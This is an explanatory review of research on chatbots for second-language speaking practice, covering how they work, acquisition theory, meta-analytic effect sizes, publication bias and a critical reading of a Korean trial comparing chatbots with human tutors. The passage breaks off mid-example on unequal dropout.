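# Conversational agents for second-language practice: evidence of learning and pedagogical risks

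## What language-practice chatbots are and how their effect is measured

A language-practice chatbot is a program that converses, in writing or aloud, with someone learning a second language (L2), meaning any language learned after the first. Universities, commercial apps and some courses for migrants now offer this practice. Researchers published trials of computer conversation partners in the 1990s, and the language app Duolingo added chatbots in 2016. Those early programs could handle only topics and phrasings their developers had anticipated. Since late 2022, most chatbots have run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce language and can converse about almost anything.

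Chatbots differ from other language software in that the conversation itself is the exercise. *Dialogue systems for language learning* (Bibauw, François and colleagues, 2022) excludes programs that explain grammar in the learner's mother tongue and programs that present isolated items to fill in or translate. The field calls the second kind conventional apps, meaning scripted exercises with fixed answers and no free conversation. The usual argument for chatbots is that a fluent human partner would be better, but many learners have none, and a program is available at any hour and can repeat itself as often as needed.

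### One exchange, step by step

The most common design for spoken chatbots, called chained or cascaded, runs three programs in sequence. If a learner of English says, "Yesterday I go to the market with my sister," speech recognition software first turns the sound into text. A large language model then receives that text, the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions, which might tell it to play a friendly neighbour, use simple words and correct mistakes in the past tense. The model writes a reply, such as "Oh, you went to the market! What did you buy?", and a text-to-speech program voices it. The learner's sentence and the reply are added to the conversation that the model receives with the learner's next turn. A text-only chatbot needs only the language model.

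The chain leaves a written transcript, which a developer can store or check before the learner hears anything. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the design for that reason. Its drawback is delay, because the waiting times of the stages add up, as *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) explains. *Conversation Coach* (2026), which compares designs in an app for rehearsing difficult workplace conversations, gives 700 to 1,000 milliseconds as typical for spoken systems. In *X-Talk*, Ma, Yu and Chen (2025) got a carefully tuned chain to answer in under a second, so the delay depends partly on engineering.

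The loss of sound matters more for language learning. According to *C3* (2025), a bilingual test of spoken dialogue models, intonation is lost when speech is converted to text, so the language model receives only the words. Suppose a learner's "ship" sounds like "sheep". If the recognition software writes "ship" because that word fits the sentence, no later stage can correct the learner's vowel. If it writes "sheep", the chatbot may reply as if the learner meant the animal.

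The alternative is a single model that takes in speech and produces speech directly. OpenAI recommends its own version for conversations that should feel immediate and let the user interrupt. A newer variant can listen and speak at the same time while a separate model does the harder reasoning in the background.

A model that works directly with speech can in principle react to a learner's accent, hesitation or tone, but some hardly do. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares speech models with chains that use the same underlying language model, and found that Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its chain. The models retained information about the manner of speaking but made little use of it, which the study attributes to training rather than design. Qwen2-Audio did behave differently from its chain. Working directly with speech therefore does not guarantee that a model will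 help with pronunciation, though the result does not settle how the newest commercial systems perform, since Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio are both openly available models.

### Scripted, goal-oriented and free conversation

Chatbots also differ in how much freedom they give the learner. In a scripted chatbot, the developer sets the content of the learner's turns in advance. In CandleTalk, an example from Bibauw and colleagues, the learner plays a noisy student. A roommate asks, "Excuse me; have you noticed how loud it is in here?", and the learner picks one of three answers, ranging from a denial to an apology, and says it aloud. The choice determines how the story continues. Other scripted programs set the meaning but let the learner choose the wording. In a restaurant scene, the learner reads an instruction to ask politely for the check, says "I would like the check please", and gets comments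 on pronunciation and grammar.

A goal-oriented chatbot gives the learner a situation and a task, and the learner has to come up with the wording. For example, a stranger asks for directions, and the learner looks at a map with the route marked and types "Turn left, in front of the coffee-shop". The stranger answers "Okay, left in front of the coffee-shop, and then?" If the learner's sentence contains a mistake, the learner sees a correction before the stranger replies.

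Free conversation has no task. In one early system, a learner introduced himself as Peter and wrote that he was happy to be a student. The program replied that it was a college student too, majoring in math, and asked what Peter's major was.

Developers once had to build task-based and free-conversation chatbots as separate programs. With a large language model, the difference may be only a few lines of instructions, and the same model can play a lost stranger in one session and chat about football in the next. The distinction still affects what learners practise, because someone giving directions must get a particular meaning across, while someone chatting freely can avoid whatever is difficult.

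### Why conversation might teach a language

Around 1980 the American linguist Stephen Krashen proposed that people acquire a language by understanding messages slightly beyond their present level, which he called *i* + 1, where *i* is the present level. Context and general knowledge help them understand the unfamiliar structures. In his view, nobody can teach speaking directly because it emerges after enough listening and reading, and correcting a learner's errors does not produce acquisition. A chatbot would then help to the extent that its messages are understandable but slightly beyond the learner's level. The learner's messages would matter mainly because they keep the chatbot talking.

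In Canada's French immersion schools, children take ordinary subjects in French, yet after years of French input, grade 10 pupils still formed the conditional correctly only a little more than half the time. Merrill Swain (1988), in *Manipulating and Complementing Content Teaching to Maximize Second Language Learning*, points out that a listener can get the gist from vocabulary and context without analysing the grammar, but speaking accurately requires that analysis. One pupil, asked in French what they would do after winning the lottery, answered with "I am going to", even though the question used the conditional. Having to produce language exposes such gaps. It also lets learners test their guesses about how the language works and, with repetition, makes speech more fluent, as Loewen and Sato (2018) explain in their research review, *Interaction and instructed second language acquisition*.

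Swain's recordings also show how little pupils speak in an ordinary class. In teacher-led lessons, the whole class together took about two turns a minute. In grade 6, excluding reading aloud, only 14% of turns were longer than a clause, or about seventeen an hour for the whole class. Teachers corrected 19% of grammatical errors. A learner alone with a chatbot takes every second turn, and this greater number of turns is probably the best theoretical argument for the technology.

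Michael Long proposed the interaction hypothesis, which combines input and output, in the early 1980s and revised it in 1996. Mackey and Gass, in their *Introduction* to a 2006 journal issue on the subject, quote Long's claim that negotiating meaning "connects input, internal learner capacities, particularly selective attention, and output". Negotiating meaning is the repair work people do when they fail to understand each other. Loewen and Sato reproduce an exchange between two learners of Spanish who are comparing pictures. One mentions a bird; the other, whose picture has five, asks "Only one?" A partner may also ask "What do you mean?" or offer to repeat. Each move shows the speaker that something went wrong and gives them a reason to say it better.

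There is good evidence that interacting with other people helps language learners. A 2007 analysis by Alison Mackey and Jaemyung Goo pooled 28 studies and found a large advantage for learners who interacted over those who did not. It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. Classroom studies find that negotiation of meaning can be infrequent even between people, and a language model that can interpret almost any broken sentence has little need for clarification.

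Corrective feedback, any response that tells or shows a learner that something was wrong, does not depend on a breakdown of that sort. Lyster and Mori (2006), in *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance*, distinguish three forms, which the sentence about the market can illustrate:

- Explicit correction names the error and supplies the right form: "You should say 'went', not 'go'."
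- A recast repeats the learner's sentence in correct form without naming the error, as the chatbot's "Oh, you went to the market!" did.
- A prompt withholds the answer and pushes the learner to find it. The partner can ask for the right form, give a hint about the rule, say "Pardon?", or repeat the mistake with a questioning tone: "Yesterday you *go*?"

Recasts are by far the most common type of corrective feedback in classrooms. Long favoured them because they keep the conversation moving, but a learner can easily mistake one for friendly agreement. Lyster and Mori use the word "uptake" for a learner's immediate reaction to feedback, whether the learner repeats the corrected form ("Yes, I went with my sister"), produces it unaided after a prompt, or responds without fixing the mistake. Uptake can also have a narrower meaning, which is reusing a word or structure that the partner has just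 used. Lyster sees more value in prompts than in recasts, because retrieving a form takes more mental work than repeating it. However, a prompt is of little use to a beginner who has never come across the word "went".

### Measuring what learners gain

The most familiar scale of language ability is the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which has six levels, from A1 (beginner) through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 (mastery). Employers, universities and immigration authorities use it. It is coarse for research because moving up one level commonly takes a hundred hours of study or more, and many chatbot studies involve far less practice than that. Researchers therefore use tests with finer scores. In a speaking test, the learner answers questions, describes a picture or plays a role, and raters score the recording either as a whole or separately for fluency, pronunciation, vocabulary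 and grammar.

The measured effect depends partly on the type of test. *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (Lyster and Saito, 2010) pooled 15 classroom studies of corrective feedback with 827 learners. The advantage over classes without feedback was about twice as large when tests asked learners to produce language freely as when they only asked learners to judge whether sentences were grammatical.

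A typical study gives learners a pre-test before the practice period and a post-test after it. Some add a delayed post-test a few weeks later to see whether the gains last. In a randomised study, learners are assigned to the chatbot or the comparison group by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. In a non-randomised study, the researcher often gives the chatbot to one existing class and compares it with another, so the effect of a better teacher or a keener class can be mistaken for an effect of the software. Attrition, the loss of participants during the study, can bias even a well-randomised study, because the learners who stay to the final test tend to be the motivated ones.

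Since every study uses its own test, researchers convert results into effect sizes. Suppose 80 learners take a speaking test marked out of 100, and chance puts 40 of them in a chatbot group and 40 in a group that simply carries on with its usual course. Both groups average 50 at the start. At the end the chatbot group averages 58 and the other group 54, and in each group the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 10. The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by that spread:

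(58 − 54) / 10 = 0.4

An effect of 0.4 means the average chatbot learner scores higher than roughly two thirds of the other group. Researchers in this field generally count 0.4 as small, 0.7 as medium and 1.0 as large. Many studies report Hedges' *g*, which reduces the figure slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. The reduction is about 1% with 40 learners in each group and about 4% with ten. The estimate is still uncertain because of chance, and with 40 learners in each group the 95% confidence interval around 0.4 runs from just below zero to above 0.8.

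If the researcher had tested only the chatbot group, the calculation would have been (58 − 50) / 10 = 0.8, double the true advantage, because it includes everything the learners picked up in their course. In the studies that Lyster and Saito pooled, classes that received corrective feedback gained 0.91 between pre-test and post-test, but even classes without it gained 0.39. Of the 100 effect sizes that Bibauw and colleagues collected on chatbots, 92 came from before-and-after measurements with no control group.

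In Lyster and Saito's data, recasts had an effect of 0.53 relative to control groups, prompts 0.83 and explicit correction 0.84. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the three on that comparison alone. In several of the explicit-correction studies, teachers deliberately led pupils into a mistake and crossed it out on the blackboard, which is quite different from correcting someone in mid-conversation.

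### Four comparisons, four questions

The size of an effect also depends on what the comparison group did. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the chatbot group always has a final mean score of 58 with a standard deviation of 10, and only the comparison group changes.

| The other group | Its final average | Effect of the chatbot | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra practice | 54 | 0.4 | Is chatbot practice better than nothing? |
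| Ordinary teaching for the same hours | 57 | 0.1 | Can it replace some class time? |
| A conventional app for the same hours | 56 | 0.2 | Does the conversation add anything? |
| A human partner for the same hours | 60 | −0.2 | Can it stand in for a person? |

All four results could be true of the same chatbot. A chatbot most easily shows a benefit when the comparison group gets no extra practice, because the chatbot group has spent more time on the language, and almost any sensible activity might have helped as much. This comparison is still the relevant one for learners who would otherwise not practise. When a study claims to compare a chatbot with ordinary teaching, the hours each group spent need checking. If the chatbot group attended the same lessons and practised with the chatbot as well, the study is really a comparison with no extra practice.

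Comparing the chatbot with a conventional app keeps the device, the novelty and the study time roughly constant. The main thing the app lacks is conversation, so better results from the chatbot would support the theories of Swain and Long. Both programs also need to cover the same vocabulary and grammar, or the post-test will favour whichever one taught what it tests.

Learning as much with a chatbot as with a human partner would be a good result for the chatbot, because human partners are scarce and expensive. But equal effectiveness is hard to establish. In a study with 20 learners per group, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in either direction. "No significant difference" in a small study may therefore mean that the chatbot matches a human partner or that the study was too small to detect a considerable gap.

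## Average gains across the controlled studies

Chatbot trials rarely have enough learners to be conclusive on their own. *Dialogue-based computer-assisted language learning systems for second language speaking development* (Hou and Min, 2025) covers 16 studies of speaking practice, 15 of which had fewer than 60 learners. Researchers therefore use meta-analysis to average the effect sizes from many studies, giving more weight to more precise results. Because chatbots, classes and tests differ, they also assume that the true effect varies between studies, and they estimate how much. A teacher deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know both the average effect and the variation.

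### The estimate for generative AI

A 2026 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues in *Review of Education* covers only generative AI such as ChatGPT and leaves out older, rule-driven chatbots. The education blogger Pedro De Bruyckere (2026) describes its results and most of the objections to them in *Does generative AI help students learn a foreign language?* The meta-analysis pools 48 controlled studies from 2023 to 2026, with 5,196 participants and 67 effect sizes. Besides conversation practice, it includes other uses of AI, such as feedback on writing.

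The average effect was 0.76, which is medium by the field's standards. The effect was much larger for speaking (1.48) than for vocabulary (0.66) or writing (0.61), and the effect on reading was not statistically significant.

Three of the effects in the pool were 5.70, 5.16 and 4.56. On a test marked out of 100, where the comparison group averages 54 and the standard deviation is 10, an effect of 5.70 would put the AI group's average at 111. Teaching almost never produces effects that large. They can come from a test made up of items that only one group studied, or from an arithmetic error. For example, dividing by the standard error instead of the standard deviation inflates the effect more than fivefold in a group of 30.

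If all 67 effects counted equally, those three alone would raise the average by about 0.2. When Zhang and colleagues removed the outliers, the average fell by a similar amount, from 0.76 to 0.57, and the speaking effect fell from 1.48 to 0.65, level with vocabulary and writing. The lower figures are the better guide, and they give little reason to think that AI helps speaking more than other skills.

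### Two generations of chatbots, one average

Older research also found effects of about 0.6. Bibauw and colleagues found an average of 0.58 across 17 studies, none of which used a chatbot like today's because the search ended in January 2018. Hou and Min searched until May 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, and found 0.61 for speaking. Li, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Promote Second Language Acquisition?*, pooled only studies of generative chatbots from 2023 onwards and found 0.58.

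Wang, Bibauw and colleagues (2026) ran the widest search, which they presented in *Hype or hope?* at a conference in Ulster in September 2026. They searched in English and Chinese, included robots and virtual reality characters, and kept 67 studies published between 2011 and 2025.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Learners | What it covers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bibauw and colleagues | 17 | 803 | Chatbots up to January 2018, all skills | 0.58 |
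| Hou and Min | 16 | 73 in the largest study | Chatbots up to May 2023, speaking only | 0.61 |
| Li and colleagues | 41 | 3,515 | Generative chatbots from 2023 | 0.58 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 48 | 5,196 | Generative AI, 2023 to 2026 | 0.76, or 0.57 without outliers |
| Wang and colleagues | 67 | 4,544 | Both generations, 2011 to 2025 | 0.61 |

Wang and colleagues could compare the two generations of chatbots directly because their pool includes studies of both. Chatbots built on large language models had the highest average effect of any technology, 0.64, but the differences between technologies were not statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference is surprising, because the newer models converse much more freely.

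### What a teacher can expect from the average

Hou and Min's average of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.89. This interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, not the range in which a new class's result is likely to fall. To estimate that range, a teacher needs the spread of the true effects, which researchers call heterogeneity.

Hou and Min split the spread into two variances. One, 0.20, measures how far whole studies differ from one another. The other, 0.18, measures how far results differ within a study, for instance between a fluency score and a grammar score for the same learners. Adding them gives the variance for a new result on a single test, and the square root turns it into a standard deviation:

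0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38, and √0.38 ≈ 0.62

If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

0.61 − 1.96 × 0.62 ≈ −0.6

0.61 + 1.96 × 0.62 ≈ 1.8

On the test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chatbot class might therefore finish between 6 points behind and 18 points ahead. About one in six true effects would be below zero, and about one in four would be above 1.0. Allowing for uncertainty in the average would widen the range slightly.

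A teacher who cares about speaking as a whole and averages scores from many tests can ignore most of the variation between tests. The remaining variance of 0.20 gives a narrower range, from −0.3 to 1.5, and lowers the chance of a negative effect to about one in twelve. The older studies in Bibauw and colleagues' pool give similar results, with variances of 0.18 and 0.08 that imply a range from −0.4 to 1.6 for a single test.

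De Bruyckere reports an I² of 92.64% for Zhang and colleagues' pool, which means that nearly all the variation between the studies' results goes beyond what chance would produce. I² does not show how wide the range of results is, because it also rises when studies are large and chance plays a smaller part.

The average gain gives teachers a reason to try a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to how much a particular class will gain. A class that gains nothing would be an ordinary result. Teachers can measure the effect by testing the class against a similar one that doesn't use a chatbot, though with 25 pupils in each the estimate would be rough.

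### Looking for the conditions that matter

The wide spread in effects is a problem partly because researchers do not know which conditions produce the large ones. Meta-analysts look for these conditions by sorting studies into groups, such as beginners and advanced learners, and comparing the average effects. But studies are not randomly assigned to these groups, so studies of beginners may also differ from the others in their chatbots, tests and length. Bibauw and colleagues call their own comparisons of this kind exploratory, and several have not held up.

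In their data, tightly guided chatbots for practising set grammar or phrases had the largest effect, at 0.87. In Hou and Min's speaking studies, the same type had an effect of 0.08, and chatbots that give the learner a task had the largest effect, at 1.04. Only one study in Hou and Min's pool used the guided type, so neither ranking is secure. The evidence on age is also unclear. Wang and colleagues found much larger gains for teenagers (1.05) than for adults (0.54) or children (0.49), whereas the 2022 analysis found similar gains for all three groups, with children slightly ahead.

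Some evidence suggests that beginners gain more. Bibauw and colleagues found effects of about 0.7 at levels A1 and A2, 0.36 at B1 and −0.33 at B2, and Hou and Min found 0.86 for beginners and 0.59 for intermediate learners. Neither difference was statistically significant. Beginners may gain more partly because a fixed amount of practice moves them further along any scale.

The firmest pattern is that learners gain far more on tests in the mode they practised. In the 2022 analysis, spoken practice had an effect of 0.84 on speaking tests and 0.19 on writing tests, while written practice had an effect of 0.65 on writing tests and 0.29 on speaking tests. Wang and colleagues found effects about two and a half times as large when test and practice matched. Their pool probably shares some studies with the earlier one, so their result is only partly independent. Typing to a chatbot seems to carry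 over only weakly to speaking, so practising aloud is better preparation for an oral exam.

Chatbots that correct learners' errors have shown no reliable advantage over those that do not. This is the most puzzling result, because correction works well in classrooms. Bibauw and colleagues found a higher average with correction (0.70 against 0.38), but the difference was not statistically significant. For speaking, Hou and Min found a lower average with correction (0.57 against 0.66), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

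Several things could explain why Hou and Min's comparison did not show a benefit from correction features. Even when a chatbot has no such feature, the learner can tell from a reply that misses the point that something went wrong. Hou and Min could only sort studies into "with" and "without" correction, so a warning about a mispronounced word counted the same as a recast in mid-conversation. They also suggest that correction can interrupt the exchange and make learners less willing to speak. Finally, the chatbots with and without correction came from different studies, so other differences between those studies could hide a benefit.

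Comparisons within one study avoid that last problem. Two dissertations in the 2022 pool, by Petersen (2010) and Wilske (2015), concluded that correction by a computer can work about as well as correction by a person. The largest effects in Zhang and colleagues' pool came from studies that used AI for feedback and assessment, which also favours feedback. So the lack of an average advantage is weak evidence against correction. Stronger conclusions require an experiment that varies only the correction, as a trial of immediate and delayed feedback does.

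### Studies that nobody published

Publication bias can inflate all these averages, because they rest on the results that researchers chose to write up and journals chose to accept. Suppose a chatbot has a true effect of 0.2, and many teams each test it with 20 learners per group. With groups this small, the observed effect must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant, and about one trial in twelve will reach it by luck. If only those trials are published, every study a meta-analyst finds will report at least three times the true effect.

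Analysts look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each result's effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Precise results cluster near the average at the top, and imprecise ones should scatter evenly to both sides at the bottom, forming an upside-down funnel. In the plots by Bibauw and colleagues and by Hou and Min, the lower left corner is nearly empty, although chance alone should produce some small studies with clearly negative results. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of asymmetry, but De Bruyckere points out that publication bias is not the only possible cause.

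Hou and Min doubt that exaggerated effects from small studies distort their average much. If they did, larger studies should show smaller effects, but sample size made no difference in their data. Bibauw and colleagues ran the same check and got the same result. The check is weak here, though, because there were hardly any large studies. Hou and Min's largest had 73 learners. Studies in the 2022 pool averaged 47, and one had as few as six per group.

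Bibauw and colleagues give another reason for suspicion, which is that nearly all the researchers in their pool had built the chatbot they were testing. The 17 studies came from only 11 teams. Developers have little reason to publish a test that their own program failed. Journal articles in the pool reported an average effect of 0.70 and conference papers 0.36, which would fit a preference for publishing positive results. But the difference was not significant, and Bibauw and colleagues attribute it to engineers using less sensitive tests. This conflict of interest has probably eased since 2022, because researchers can now test ChatGPT instead of building their own chatbot.

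### Extra practice and a study that tried to match it

De Bruyckere doubts that the comparison groups in the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled were a fair match. Students who use ChatGPT to improve a text, for example, get immediate feedback and revise several times, while the comparison group may write the same text with no such help. Any advantage could come from support that a teacher or classmate might also have given. Zhang and colleagues sort their comparison groups into ordinary teaching, other technology and work without support, but this does not make the conditions within any one study comparable.

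Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, raise the same objection to research on ChatGPT across school and university subjects. They argue that nobody can yet confidently credit the gains to ChatGPT because so many comparison groups are mismatched or poorly described, and that the pooled averages may be too high or too low as a result.

The older average of 0.58 is also limited, because Bibauw and colleagues defined their comparison as no treatment. It therefore indicates only whether chatbot practice is better than nothing. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier meta-analyses for not separating comparisons with human partners from comparisons with classroom teaching. Their own conference summary does not separate them either. They have submitted the full analysis to the journal *ReCALL*.

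Nguyen (2025), in *AI for English speaking practice*, followed 240 second-year students at four institutions in Vietnam for 16 weeks. Half used an app called SpeakAI for 30 minutes a day, five days a week, alongside their normal English classes. The app holds simulated conversations, adjusts their difficulty, and uses speech recognition to correct the learner. The abstract reports an overall effect size of 1.11, nearly twice the average in the meta-analyses.

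The comparison group did paired dialogues, presentations and guided discussions for an average of 139 minutes a week, and the app group practised for 142. Eight instructors each taught students from both groups. Certified examiners, who did not know who had used the app, scored the students on the speaking part of IELTS, an international English exam with a scale from 0 to 9.

| Group | Score before | Score after | Gain | Effect size |
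|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakAI | 5.43 | 6.21 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Other speaking practice | 5.39 | 5.68 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Difference | | | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The 1.11 is the app group's before-and-after gain, which includes any learning from ordinary English classes. The app group's advantage over the comparison group is 0.72, or about half an IELTS band. Nguyen compares the 1.11 with an average of 0.812 from an earlier meta-analysis by Xu and Wang and concludes that the app did better than usual. If that average comes from comparisons with control groups, the comparable figure is 0.72, which is lower.

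Half a band is still a considerable advantage, and extra time on English can't explain it, because the design gave both groups equal time. But the app group may have spent more of that time speaking. In a paired dialogue each student speaks for at most half the time, and during a presentation everyone else listens, whereas a student alone with an app answers every turn. The app also corrected its users, and Nguyen describes no equivalent for the other group. The advantage was largest for fluency (0.86) and pronunciation (0.78) and smaller for vocabulary (0.54) and grammar (0.50), as one would expect if the app helped mainly by giving students more time to talk.

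A school that cannot give each student a patient partner may not care which of these ingredients produced the gains. The question matters more for the claim that conversation with a machine has a special benefit of its own. A randomised trial in South Korea comes closer to testing that claim because it compares a chatbot with human tutors.

It is also unclear how Nguyen assigned students to groups. Nguyen calls the study quasi-experimental and says randomisation was impractical, but also reports assigning students at random within categories such as major and starting level. The result is more trustworthy if the assignment was random. About 16% of students in each group missed the final test, so these absences probably did not create the difference between the groups.

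### Novelty

Students often work harder with a tool while its novelty lasts, so a short trial can overstate a chatbot's effect over a school year. Li and colleagues found especially large effects in interventions of one to seven days. In the 2022 pool, practice lasting a week or less had an effect of 0.97, against 0.53 for longer practice, though the difference could be due to chance.

Either novelty or differences in the tests would explain this pattern. A three-day study typically teaches a short list of words or one grammatical structure and then tests exactly that, whereas a study lasting a term tends to measure general ability, which improves slowly. If novelty is responsible, the benefit disappears with time, but if the tests are, it may persist and be harder to detect.

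Nguyen's study offers some evidence that engagement does not fade quickly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the app group's emotional engagement rose from 3.35 at the start to 3.92 halfway through and 4.25 at the end. These scores come from a questionnaire, and students who know they are trying a new tool may answer generously. Even so, the study ran for 16 weeks, which is long for this field. In *Can generative AI really improve language learning?*, Saarela, Gunasekara and Kumarage (2026) pooled 51 studies and found a large positive average effect, but they note that most of the interventions were relatively short and that many studies relied on learners' self-reports.

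### Performing with help and having learned

A student who writes a better essay with ChatGPT may not have learned to write better, so measuring learning requires a test without the chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys experiments that include such a test. In one, students who practised mathematics with GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, solved more practice problems than a group without AI but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an unaided exam. Students whose version of GPT-4 was instructed to withhold direct answers scored about the same as the group without AI (−0.01).

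Programming education shows a similar gap. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools ten studies of what programming students learned and reports an effect of 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Results vary widely between the studies, possibly in part because some students could still use the AI during the test.

How far this carries over to language practice depends on the task. ChatGPT can write a whole paragraph for a student, who may learn nothing from handing it in. In conversation, the learner has to produce every turn, so the program can do less of the work. It can still make conversation easier than it will be with other people, for instance by understanding sentences that would confuse a stranger. Nguyen's students spoke to an examiner without the app, so their gains were in unaided speaking. The worry is more serious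 for the writing studies in Zhang and colleagues' pool.

Researchers wrote most of the tests in the pool themselves, so the tests may favour what the chatbot group was taught. Only 13 of the 48 studies used a standardised test. The survey of unassisted tests describes an experiment in Nigeria that randomly assigned 759 secondary school students to practise English with a chatbot or to a group without one. The survey leaves out the experiment's overall score because it also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, which only the chatbot group had been taught.

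It is least certain whether the gains last. Only four of Zhang and colleagues' 48 studies tested learners again after a delay. The other meta-analyses are more encouraging. Bibauw and colleagues found an average effect of 0.59 on immediate tests and 0.56 on delayed ones, and Wang and colleagues found 0.58 and 0.92. The rise in Wang and colleagues' averages more likely comes from differences between the studies that used delayed tests and those that didn't, perhaps better chatbots or keener learners, than from learners improving after they stopped practising. Without a comparison group, delayed scores can also reflect whatever else learners studied in the meantime. Still, the averages give no sign that the gains vanish within weeks.

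### Why positive averages keep recurring

The best reply to these doubts is that studies keep finding a positive effect. Bibauw and colleagues found no trend over time in the effects of studies from 1999 to 2017. The average effect has stayed close to 0.6 across scripted programs, voice assistants and large language models, in reviews by different teams with different inclusion rules. It is also near the 0.75 that Mackey and Goo found for learners who interacted with other people. This consistency would be hard to explain if chatbot practice did nothing.

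The reply is a good argument that the average effect is at least positive. The objection that most early effects came from before-and-after tests does not apply to Zhang and colleagues' studies, all of which had comparison groups and 25 of which were randomised. Their average is still 0.57 without the outliers. To bring it down to zero, there would have to be as many unpublished results as published ones, and they would have to be as negative as the published ones are positive, which is hard to believe.

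It would take much less to halve the average. Adding an equal number of unpublished results showing no effect would do it, and weak comparison groups and tests that favor the chatbot might too. De Bruyckere also complains that Zhang and colleagues rated the quality of each study but did not check whether the average holds when only the soundest studies are included. Agreement between the meta-analyses does not rule out these problems, because they draw partly on the same studies, and any flaw those studies share affects every average. A true effect of about 0.3 for extra practice with a chatbot would fit the evidence nearly as well as one of 0.6.

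The stability of the average could also be evidence against the technology. If much better conversation has not produced clearly better learning, the quality of the conversation may matter little, and the benefit may come from learners spending more time producing the language. In that case, a simple program, a classmate or a set of exercises might work as well if the learner used it as much. Alternatively, the new chatbots may be better in ways that short studies with home-made tests cannot detect. Bibauw (2025), in *New Conversations, New Evidence*, sees the field moving from comparing technologies towards comparing how teachers and learners use them. To choose between the two explanations, researchers also need comparison groups that get the same amount of practice from another source.

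## Chatbot against human tutor: a randomised trial in South Korea

If chatbots help mainly by giving learners more time to talk, a human tutor who offers the same amount of talk should help about as much. Cheon, Choi and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Generative AI Agents in Language Learning*. They recruited 363 people through online communities of Korean university students and randomly assigned them to three groups of 121 for four weeks. One group had 20-minute phone calls with native English-speaking instructors three times a week. Another talked with a chatbot in a mobile app on the same schedule. The third used the same app whenever and for as long as they liked.

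The chatbot holds spoken conversations that draw on the learner's interests and earlier sessions. It corrects grammar and suggests other phrasings as the learner talks, then gives fuller feedback at the end. The company that developed the app partnered with the researchers on the trial.

Before and after the four weeks, participants took a mock TOEIC Speaking test, an English exam that Korean undergraduates commonly take. The second test had new questions. Software transcribed the recordings. Cheon and colleagues measured the variety of the participants' vocabulary but did not have anyone rate how well they spoke.

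### The outcome and the results

Their measure, the type-token ratio, is the number of different words a person uses divided by the total number of words, times 100. A learner who uses 100 different words in a 200-word answer scores 50. The outcome is the percentage change in each learner's ratio between the two tests, so a rise from 50 to 52 is a 4% improvement.

The two chatbot groups together improved by 4.26 percentage points more than the group with tutors, a difference significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. The advantage was 2.52 points on the fixed timetable, which was not significant, and 5.90 points with unlimited use, which was significant at the 5% level. The differences are small in absolute terms. If a learner with a tutor stayed at a ratio of 50, a comparable learner with the unlimited chatbot would reach about 53.

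| | Human tutors | Chatbot, fixed timetable | Chatbot, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| People left after dropouts and exclusions | 99 | 72 | 77 |
| Average practice in four weeks | 211 minutes | 104 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Median practice | 220 minutes | 71 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Average number of sessions | 10.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Advantage over tutors (95% confidence interval) | | 2.52 (−2.6 to 7.6) | 5.90 (0.8 to 11.0) |

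Cheon and colleagues conclude that chatbots are at least as effective as human tutors, and that learners do best when they set their own pace. The rows on practice time and remaining participants cast doubt on both conclusions.

### How much the groups practised

The timetable allowed for 240 minutes of practice over the month. Learners with tutors came close to that. Chatbot users practised about half as long on average, and half of them did little more than an hour.

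The group without limits practised no more than the group with a timetable. The timetable was not strict, since one learner in that group practised for 394 minutes. The two chatbot groups therefore practised in almost the same way, and their results differed by 3.4 points, only slightly more than the standard error of each estimate (2.6). Choosing when to practise might help even when the total time is the same, but chance seems the more likely explanation.

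Cheon and colleagues' estimate of 4.26 comes from a regression that adjusts for age, gender, other study materials and the number, length and spacing of sessions. It therefore estimates how chatbot learners would have compared with tutored learners if both had practised equally, but chatbot users practised about 110 minutes less. In the regression, each extra second of practice is associated with about 0.001 points, or 3.6 points an hour, so 110 minutes corresponds to 6.6 points. If the people in the final analysis practised about as much as the groups in the table, the unadjusted difference between the groups could have favoured the tutors.

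The estimate for practice time is very imprecise and has the opposite sign in another of the paper's regressions, so this calculation does not show that the tutors were more effective. But the paper gives no average ratio for any group, so readers can't check the raw difference between groups. Someone deciding what to offer learners needs that figure, because low use is part of the effect of offering a chatbot.

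A more favourable reading is that chatbot users kept up with tutored learners with half as much practice, which would make the chatbot more efficient. This holds only if the groups were still comparable at the end of the trial and the type-token ratio is a sound measure of speaking.

### Who was left at the end

The three groups also lost participants at different rates. Dropout and the removal of outliers cut the tutor group by 18%, the chatbot group with a timetable by 40% and the chatbot group without limits by 36%. Another 24 people did not answer the survey, and 43 more did not finish the second speaking test. The main analysis covers 181 people, half of those who started, and Cheon and colleagues do not report how many were in each group.

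An example with invented numbers shows how unequal losses can create an advantage. Suppose chatbots and tutors work equally well. In every group of 121, 72 committed learners would improve their ratio by 6% and 49 less committed ones by 1%. The chatbot group loses all 49 of the less committed, so the average gain among those left is 6%. The tutor group loses only 22 of them and keeps 27:

(72 × 6 + 27 × 1) / 99 ≈ 4.6

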